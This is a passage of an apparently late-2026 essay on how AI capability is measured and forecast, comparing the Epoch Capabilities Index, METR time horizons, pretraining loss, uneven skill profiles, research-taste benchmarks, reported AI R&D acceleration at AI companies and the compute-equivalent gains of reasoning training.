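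According to Lewis, Epoch AI's guide to the index treats the ECI as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are. The ECI's match with METR's time horizons looks like the best support for this, because METR measures something concrete. Whether that support is independent depends on how METR calculates the time horizons.

### Time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Its staff and contractors first find out how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. One task, speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours. METR then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

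P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the logarithms are natural and the slope is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete two-thirds of half-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

This is the ECI's formula, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the time humans take in place of difficulty. METR has the advantage of measuring difficulty directly instead of inferring it from models' scores. But a close match between the ECI and log time horizons is less surprising because both come from the same kind of curve.

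The formula also explains why the logarithm of the horizon follows the raw score. METR's tasks range from very short to many hours long and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the horizon brings roughly the same number of new tasks within reach. Lewis found that a doubling corresponds to about 6 percentage points in raw score. A model that improves from 50% to 56% has doubled its horizon, and improving from 56% to 62% doubles it again. The same results therefore show steady progress when charted as raw scores and accelerating growth when charted as horizons in minutes.

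Lewis doubts that minutes are a ratio scale of ability, though they are one of time. The time a person needs seems to rise exponentially with difficulty. A child who hasn't learned the times tables may take far longer to multiply two numbers than an adult who has memorised the answer, and an adult who isn't a mathematician might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that takes a maths PhD student an hour. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers at tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. Few people would call the engineers ten times as able, but if METR had timed them instead of the testers, the same tasks would have counted as about a tenth as long.

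One argument for treating minutes of task length as equal units is that employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. But there is little evidence for this. While the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

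Measuring ability in minutes also makes recent progress look implausibly large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The difference, 426 minutes, is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If minutes were equal units of ability, this minor update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing. METR's estimates are very uncertain for horizons this long. Under the stricter standard of 80% success, the update is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress, but that is still hard to believe.

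### Prediction error as a yardstick

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If the probability is 10%, the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, which is about 2.3. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a long text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

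OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which models began solving open mathematical problems. This means the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

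Loss changes more regularly with compute than any benchmark score does. In fitted scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar share of the remaining error that scale can remove, so the absolute drop gets smaller each time. But OpenAI plotted its figures against dates, and Raschka would have liked to see them plotted against training FLOP. Without the compute data, outsiders can't calculate from OpenAI's figures how much loss falls with each tenfold increase.

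The relationship between loss and useful ability is much less clear. GPT-3.5 and models that solve open problems in mathematics differ by ten percentage points in typical next-token probability, and nobody could have worked out the difference in ability from the probabilities alone. Mowshowitz quotes a similar complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Lewis compares loss to vocabulary size, which can be counted exactly and is correlated with intelligence. But growing from 2,000 words to 3,000 improves someone's command of a language more than growing from 30,000 to 31,000.

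This affects how to interpret the recent acceleration in OpenAI's results. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Ability may also have started to grow faster, but the loss figures don't show that it grew seven times faster. A small further drop in loss could also bring a very large change in what models can do, as in the mathematician's version of the vocabulary problem.

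### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common yardstick in November 2026, based on his view that a language model is mainly a compressor of data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. He sees most other methods as ways to harness the intelligence that compression produces. Under his proposal, companies would not pass the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for such limits on 30 November.

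Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by adjusting their training or the format of the test, and a cap on it would encourage them to focus more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

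Kaplan illustrated the first drawback by comparing loss with Anthropic's version of the ECI. That version adds internal benchmarks to public ones, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the figures for four OpenAI models. The last column adds the scores from Ho and colleagues.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' score |
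|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores below both o1 and o3. Loss therefore doesn't reliably predict the order of finished models' scores or the gaps between them. It may still work for base models, which Pachocki's measurements cover.

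The two indexes space the models in nearly the same proportions. For any two models in the table, each point of difference in the last column corresponds to 28 to 31 points on Anthropic's index. So the spacing doesn't seem to depend much on which company collected the scores. But both indexes use the same kind of formula and share many benchmarks, so any error from the assumed curve would affect both.

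### The same generations on different scales

The choice of scale matters most when a forecaster compares one generation of models with the next. Lewis calculates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when measured in minutes of time horizon.

A formula from Ho and colleagues provides a check. They estimate that a model's horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability score. That gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. GPT-3's horizon was a matter of seconds, and the table tries three values:

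| Assumed horizon of GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Ratio of steps in minutes | Ratio of steps in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3.7 minutes, or 5.5 doublings | 177 minutes, or 5.6 doublings | 48 | 1.0 |
| 10 seconds | 3.6 minutes, or 4.5 doublings | 177 minutes, or 5.6 doublings | 49 | 1.2 |
| 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes, or 2.9 doublings | 177 minutes, or 5.6 doublings | 54 | 1.9 |

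The formula is only approximate, which may be why it gives a ratio near 50 instead of 30. Either way, the later step is far larger in minutes. GPT-3's exact horizon makes little difference to that comparison, because the earlier step can't be longer than GPT-4's horizon. Measured in doublings (the logarithmic scale), the two steps are about equal if GPT-3 could manage tasks of 5 or 10 seconds, but the later step is nearly twice as large if GPT-3 could manage tasks of 30 seconds.

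Newer models show the same contrast. The update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was more than twice as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when measured in minutes, but less than a quarter as large when measured in doublings.

The ECI can't be used to confirm that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was comparable to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because it doesn't cover GPT-3. Epoch AI now fits the index to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, but leaves out models released before 2023 because too few test results exist for them. At a constant 0.39 points per OOM, the 2.5 to 4 OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would add 1.0 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.05 for the later step, but the comparison is supposed to test whether the rate is constant.

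GPT-4 scored so close to the ceiling on MMLU that GPT-5 could have gained at most about 7 points, a sixth of what GPT-4 gained over GPT-3. Both steps took around 2.5 to 4 OOMs of effective compute, so the ratio between the gains is roughly the ratio between the ability rates. From the first step to the second, the rate fell by at least five-sixths when measured in MMLU points, rose 30-fold or more in minutes of time horizon, and stayed the same or almost doubled in doublings of time horizon.

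MMLU has a known ceiling, and measuring ability in minutes leads to absurd conclusions about minor updates. That leaves the logarithmic scales as the most plausible, but mainly because they match people's impressions that the generations were similar steps. Those impressions are too loose to distinguish a constant rate from one that nearly doubled, though they can rule out one that changed by a factor of 30.

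### What remains if only the order is known

A forecaster who trusts only the ranking of models by ability can still say that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, and that among models trained the same way, those with more compute are generally better. The forecaster can also compare two gains when one includes the other. For example, the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4 must be larger than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because it also includes the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But the ranking isn't enough to tell whether the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because those gains don't overlap.

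Effective compute can also be measured without equal units, at least in principle. To find how much compute a new technique saves, researchers only need two models that perform equally well, and those models will be equal on any scale that ranks models in the same order. Ho and colleagues tried this, but their estimates ranged from a 2-fold to a 400-fold saving per year, with a median of about tenfold, so they trust this method less than their main one. The main method gives steadier estimates partly because it assumes a straight-line relationship between capability and the logarithm of compute, which requires equal units.

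Comparing models with people also doesn't require equal units of ability. GPT-4's percentile on the LSAT depends only on how many candidates did better, and Greenblatt's rule that each tenfold increase in compute improves a model's rank 20-fold also uses only rank. Standard deviations (SDs) are fine as another way to write percentiles, but they become a problem when a forecaster assumes that the second SD represents as much ability as the first.

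Without equal units, nobody can say whether returns to compute are constant, growing or shrinking, or whether the next five OOMs will bring as large a jump as the last five. Aschenbrenner's forecast would be reduced to the prediction that models with five more OOMs will be better than GPT-4. He could still predict that they would outperform PhDs, since that claim is about order rather than size, but he couldn't base the prediction on adding a second jump equal to the first.

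Lewis doesn't think we have to give up quite that much. People can often rank gaps roughly without any units. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is much larger than the one between the United States and Iceland, though no one has a unit of democracy. Temperature also started out without a proper scale. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly, and scientists needed a long period of better theory and instruments to settle what a degree was. Existing measures of AI disagree far more than the thermometers did, so Lewis doesn't expect a quick solution.

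In the meantime, Lewis suggests replacing questions about general ability with specific ones, such as how much customers will pay for a better model or how many security breaches involve AI. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another post on the same forum, recommends tracking particular milestones and comparing sample outputs from different models side by side. Researchers can make the compute question specific too, by estimating how many OOMs separate a model that fails the bar exam from one that passes it. They would not have to decide how much ability lies in between, but they would need a new estimate for every milestone, and the next one may take more or fewer OOMs than the last.

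## Uneven skills and the label "expert level"

Passing the bar exam is better evidence that a person can do a lawyer's work than that a model can. The exam covers a small part of that work, but people who pass can usually learn the rest. They can also read a calendar, remember a client from one week to the next and notice a missing page. Examiners don't test these skills because almost everyone who can pass the exam already has them.

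The shortcut works because people's abilities are correlated, as IQ tests show. If scores on two skills follow bell curves, a simple formula gives the best guess about the untested one:

expected score on skill B = r × score on skill A

Both scores are in SDs from the mean, and r is the correlation between the skills. If r is 0.5, people 2 SDs above the mean in vocabulary will average 1 SD above the mean in arithmetic. But r comes from testing many people, so the formula holds only for the population they belong to. A model 2 SDs above the human mean in vocabulary could have any arithmetic score.

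The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the correlation between models' abilities, meaning that models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. This helps to compare models with each other but not with people. Every model could be brilliant at maths and poor at counting objects by human standards, even if the best model at maths were also the best at counting.

### Ten abilities in two models

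*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores ten broad abilities separately. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means that a model matches a well-educated adult in all ten. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

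| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

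The two models are 2.4 to 4 OOMs of effective compute apart, so the total score rose by 7.5 to 12.5 points per OOM. The gains varied widely by ability. Reasoning, scored out of 10, gained up to 2.9 points per OOM, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory gained nothing. Knowledge barely improved because GPT-4 already had nearly full marks. The gain in hearing probably has little to do with compute, since GPT-4 took only text and images.

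The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to reward breadth. On the first four abilities in the table, which are roughly the ones that school exams cover, GPT-4 scores 45% and GPT-5 scores 90%. On the other six, they score 15% and 35%. A forecaster could therefore use the same results to describe GPT-5 as close to an educated adult or as far below one.

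The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so no later model can score higher in mathematics than GPT-5's 10. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that current models are far smarter than educated people at some tasks, but the total score doesn't reflect this.

### Easy questions

An expert should also be dependable at easy things. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and they chose questions that at least one leading model had sometimes got wrong. Each model answered every question six times.

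The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. The five averaged 86% on that measure. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91% on a single try and 63% on the consistency measure.

Small error rates compound when a model has to answer a question correctly 16 times out of 16. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have scored about 70% across all 16 tries. It scored 92.4% because it tended to fail the same few questions every time.

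Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency score by 42 points on maths and symbol questions but only 3 on vision.

Models tended to do worse on the types of question that people did better on. Across 19 types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the types that people did best on and models did worst on.

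These results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. A single person got 90.8% of the original questions right, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that across the whole set. All four people were right on only 86 of the 136 original questions, or 63%. Nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%. The study is better evidence that models have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people than that their overall level is lower.

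### PhD questions and open problems

Forecasters often cite GPQA as a measure of expert-level ability. Rein and colleagues published this multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry in 2023. They wanted questions that specialists could answer but whose answers outsiders couldn't look up. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with the web and half an hour per question, and GPT-4 got 39%.

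By early 2026, models had little room left to improve on this test. AI Stats, a site that tracks benchmark scores, lists 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Diamond subset, which contains the most carefully checked questions. PhD-holders whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored about 70% on that subset. A single model therefore now answers such questions much better than the typical specialist, and does so in three sciences. But answering multiple-choice questions is a small part of what a scientist does.

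Mathematics offers stronger evidence, because a proof is the actual product of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Models have also been used to solve open problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

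No mathematician had managed either while the problems were open, so on these problems AI went beyond the best humans. But it worked differently from a single mathematician. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, according to Live Science, and Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude overtook him near the end.

A model that is very good at mathematics may still lack ordinary good sense. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. This is one reviewer's summary of mostly negative feedback, not a measurement. Still, we would expect a human mathematician with the same results to understand what was being asked.

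### Two thresholds, different amounts of compute

If skills improve at different speeds, the compute needed to go from ordinary to expert depends on the skill. Science questions and mathematics are convenient to compare because GPT-4 passed an ordinary human standard in both. It beat the skilled outsiders on GPQA and, unlike GPT-3.5, scored above the median on GRE quantitative.

The table estimates the effective compute between the two thresholds. It assumes that growth continued at the rates used in the earlier estimates for GPT-5, from 1 OOM a year to 4 OOMs in 29 months.

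| Skill | Ordinary standard passed | Expert standard passed | OOMs between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPT-4, March 2023 (skilled outsiders) | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 (PhD-holders) | 1.5–2.5 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4, March 2023 (median GRE taker) | OpenAI's agents, September 2026 (best mathematicians) | 3.5–5.8 |
| Easy questions that models tend to miss | Models since late July 2026 (one typical person) | Not yet (a perfect score) | Unknown |

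Mathematics took 2.3 times as many OOMs as science questions, whichever growth rate is right. Much of the difference comes from the meaning of "expert", which is a typical PhD-holder for GPQA and the best mathematicians alive for mathematics. The gap between these standards could be worth a couple of OOMs, so forecasters need to say which one they mean when they predict how many OOMs it takes models to reach expert level.

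On the easy questions, all 12 models that beat the typical person's 90.8% came out after late July 2026. By then models were also about to pass the best mathematicians. So after the same number of OOMs, AI was beyond every human at math and slightly ahead of an ordinary person on the easy questions. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, so this is close to the widest gap they could have found.

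The same figures give a rough rate in SDs. GPT-4's GRE score was 0.3 SDs above the median. If the best mathematicians are about 5 SDs above the median, AI gained 4.7 SDs over 3.5 to 5.8 OOMs, or 0.8 to 1.3 SDs per OOM. That range includes Greenblatt's 1.2, but the estimate puts an exam score and a research result on the same scale and treats thousands of agents as one candidate. On the easy questions, AI was only just above the typical person after the same increase in OOMs.

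Language models cross the range of human ability in some skills within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players have to discover, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed.

Even then, the date of the crossing depends on the software used to run the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Two forecasters could therefore assign the same model very different levels on the same games.

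### Judging research

Takeoff forecasts depend heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate and learning from the results. This skill is harder to test than mathematical ability, because nobody can check a research plan the way the proof-checking program Lean checks a proof.

TastyBench, an early attempt to measure research taste, ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly each gained citations. It then gave models short descriptions of two papers' ideas and asked which would do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were about equally bad at this. But fashionable topics and famous authors also attract citations, so a poor score doesn't prove poor taste.

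*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' opinions instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, did so 60% of the time, and most models did about as well as chance.

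Newer models haven't closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found two newer models near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra below it. The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, which is too imprecise to rank the models. But the results suggest that the large gains in mathematics didn't carry over to this test.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable used very few tokens. A deeper problem is that the test rewards agreement with the researchers, so a model would lose a mark for finding a flaw that they had all missed.

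Two other tests offer some support for this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) checked whether AI agents' ideas matched papers that researchers later wrote. Ideas with no match could still have been good ideas that people overlooked, but experts who didn't know their origin judged them less feasible than human papers that also had no match. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B approved almost every proposal and caught only 5% of those that experts considered weak. A harsher prompt raised that to 56%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the good ones. The model is old now, and its sensitivity to the prompt's wording may matter more than its score.

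Results are very different when an experiment supplies the answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research. They could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. The best expert attempt took 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

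AI agents also did well on clearly defined problems in alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. At Anthropic, agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures of AI models. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

The obvious explanation is that these problems have scores. An agent can try an idea, check its score and try another idea, whereas a researcher comparing two proposals has no score to check. Jaffe and Sherburn note that they chose tasks with quick feedback.

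But having a score to improve isn't always enough for models to succeed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents could measure their progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, yet the best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement reported in the paper. This was one invention, so the result may not hold for others, but it suggests that finding a new method is harder for models than choosing good experiments within a problem someone else has set.

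### The 2027 forecast, a year early

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that by 2027 models could do an AI researcher's job and outperform PhDs and other experts. In December 2026, with a year to go, models clearly outperform experts on science questions and on some open problems in mathematics. It is less clear whether they can do an AI researcher's job, and the companies best placed to know disagree.

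Anthropic estimated in September that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Another internal test measured whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

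An outside team from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

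Some readers took the assessment as a sign that AI was progressing faster than forecast. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that the company had already passed that point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

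Google DeepMind's figures were more modest. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent Gemini releases. He gave no new figure, so it is hard to tell whether the company's position changed or only its emphasis.

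AI could double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments very quickly while people still chose the projects, so a doubled pace doesn't show that the forecast has come true. This division of work would fit the tests, in which models beat experts at problems with a score but not at judging proposals. On this evidence, Aschenbrenner's date looks reasonable for much of the job but could be too early for the part that depends on judgement. However, if Claude's share of research keeps growing as it did between February and August, a lot could change in a year.

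### Averages and the skills that matter

Defenders of a single ability rate can accept that each skill improves in bursts. The bursts come at different times, so an average over many skills may still rise steadily. Hendrycks and colleagues' total score rose 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although three of the abilities it includes didn't change. The unevenness may not matter much for comparing models or predicting an average score.

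Uneven skills matter when a job needs several skills at once. Suppose a job has five parts, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each part right 81% of the time completes about 35% of jobs. Another model gets four parts right 99% of the time and the fifth only 10% of the time. It has the same average but completes fewer than 10% of jobs. If its developer then raises the fifth skill to 99%, the average rises by 18 points and the share of completed jobs rises to 95%. A smooth trend in the average can therefore hide a sudden jump in usefulness when the weakest skill improves.

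A company can also work around a weak skill, as Jaffe and Sherburn did by giving the coding to another agent. People can do the parts that models can't, which is roughly how the AI companies describe their current research.

Another reply is that most skills are irrelevant to takeoff, so forecasters should measure the rate only on the few that AI research requires. A model could automate that research and transform the field without being able to count coffee mugs. This is a good reason to ignore many embarrassing failures, but the research skills don't share a single rate either. In Jaffe and Sherburn's results, how efficiently leading models used experiments had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout. At the growth rates used above, efficiency doubled once per 0.25 to 0.4 OOMs and quality once per 1.2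 to 2 OOMs, for the same models working on the same eight problems.

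## Reasoning models and the change in training methods

Most estimates of the ability rate treat all OOMs of effective compute as roughly equivalent. That was a fair simplification from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when nearly all the added compute went into pretraining. Since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, developers have also used large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and for long reasoning at inference. Forecasters now have three kinds of compute to count and no agreed way to convert between them.

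### Three kinds of compute

RL works best on problems with answers that a computer can check. The developer gives the model a maths problem, the model writes several solutions with full working, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce solutions like those that scored above the group's average. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem.

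Through this training, a model also learns to make good use of more thinking time. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that its accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of RL compute and, separately, with the logarithm of inference compute. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 placed among the top 500 US students on the AIME and at the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

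Developers started with very little RL. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The amount then grew quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3, released in April 2025, as for o1. By July 2025, judging by a chart from xAI, Grok 4 had received about as much compute in RL as in pretraining.

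### Reasoning training in units of pretraining

One way to convert a reasoning model's advantage into compute is to estimate how much more pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to match it. This estimate is called a compute-equivalent gain, a unit Tom Davidson and co-authors used in their 2023 survey of post-training techniques, which Aschenbrenner cited.

Epoch AI applied the method to early reasoning models. It took ordinary models from one family, such as the GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their benchmark scores. In its simplest form, the curve is:

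score = σ(a(log₁₀ F − m))

F is pretraining compute, m is the value of log₁₀ F at which the score reaches 50%, and a is the slope. The next step is to find F*, the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divide it by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model came from:

compute-equivalent gain = F* ÷ F of the ordinary model

Suppose the curve reaches 50% at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 73% at 4 × 10²⁶. If reasoning training raises a model pretrained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 73%, it has the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

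Epoch AI estimated that o1's improvement over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to increasing training compute about 9-fold. The gains on the MATH benchmark and a mock version of the AIME were also around tenfold. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10. The developers probably used less than 20% more training compute to achieve these gains.

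The scores from Ho and colleagues provide a rough check on a broader set of benchmarks. On their scale, o1 is 0.51 points above GPT-4o. At 0.39 points per OOM, that difference equals 1.3 OOMs of training compute, or a 20-fold increase. The estimate is 13-fold with the steepest of the LLaMA slopes and 70-fold with the shallowest. All of these are large gains for a small addition to training, but they differ too much to give a precise conversion.

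The S-shaped curve is least reliable near the top of a benchmark. On the example curve above, improving from 50% to 52% requires multiplying compute by 1.2, while improving from 97% to 99% requires multiplying it by 13. A few lucky answers near the top could therefore change the estimate by an OOM. If the reasoning model outscores every ordinary model in the family, the estimate also depends on how the curve continues beyond the data. For very large gains, there may not be enough text for the equivalent pretraining run.

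Epoch AI points out a bias in the other direction. Newer models in the GPT series had better pretraining methods as well as more compute. Because the curve relates their improvement to compute alone, it overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning.

It was also unclear which models to compare. Epoch AI considered its comparison of GPT-4o with o3 the most speculative, because OpenAI might have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1. But Kaplan's loss figures are almost identical for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so the three models had almost equally good pretraining whether or not they shared a base. That makes the comparison look more reasonable.

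The largest problem is that reasoning models also use more inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without its "extended thinking" mode, which multiplied the number by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributed the Claude models' gain about equally to training and extended thinking. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used Epoch's data to compare the same models at equal numbers of tokens and concluded that most of the improvement came from longer reasoning, with answers about 30 times as long. The two conclusions are compatible because Epoch counted the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 produced in its ordinary mode as part of the gain from training.

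### Trading reinforcement learning for inference

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used OpenAI's two o1 charts to compare the gains from RL and inference compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. RL compute therefore had to grow by roughly twice as many orders of magnitude for the same improvement, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

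Ord found similar results in later charts. During training, o1 and then o3 improved from about 26% to 88% on another version of the AIME over four OOMs of RL, or 15.5 points per OOM, which is close to the first estimate. With ten times the RL compute of o1, o3 matched o1's scores using about a third as many tokens, so one OOM of RL reduced inference compute by about half an OOM. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord had to assume OpenAI had again increased RL compute tenfold.

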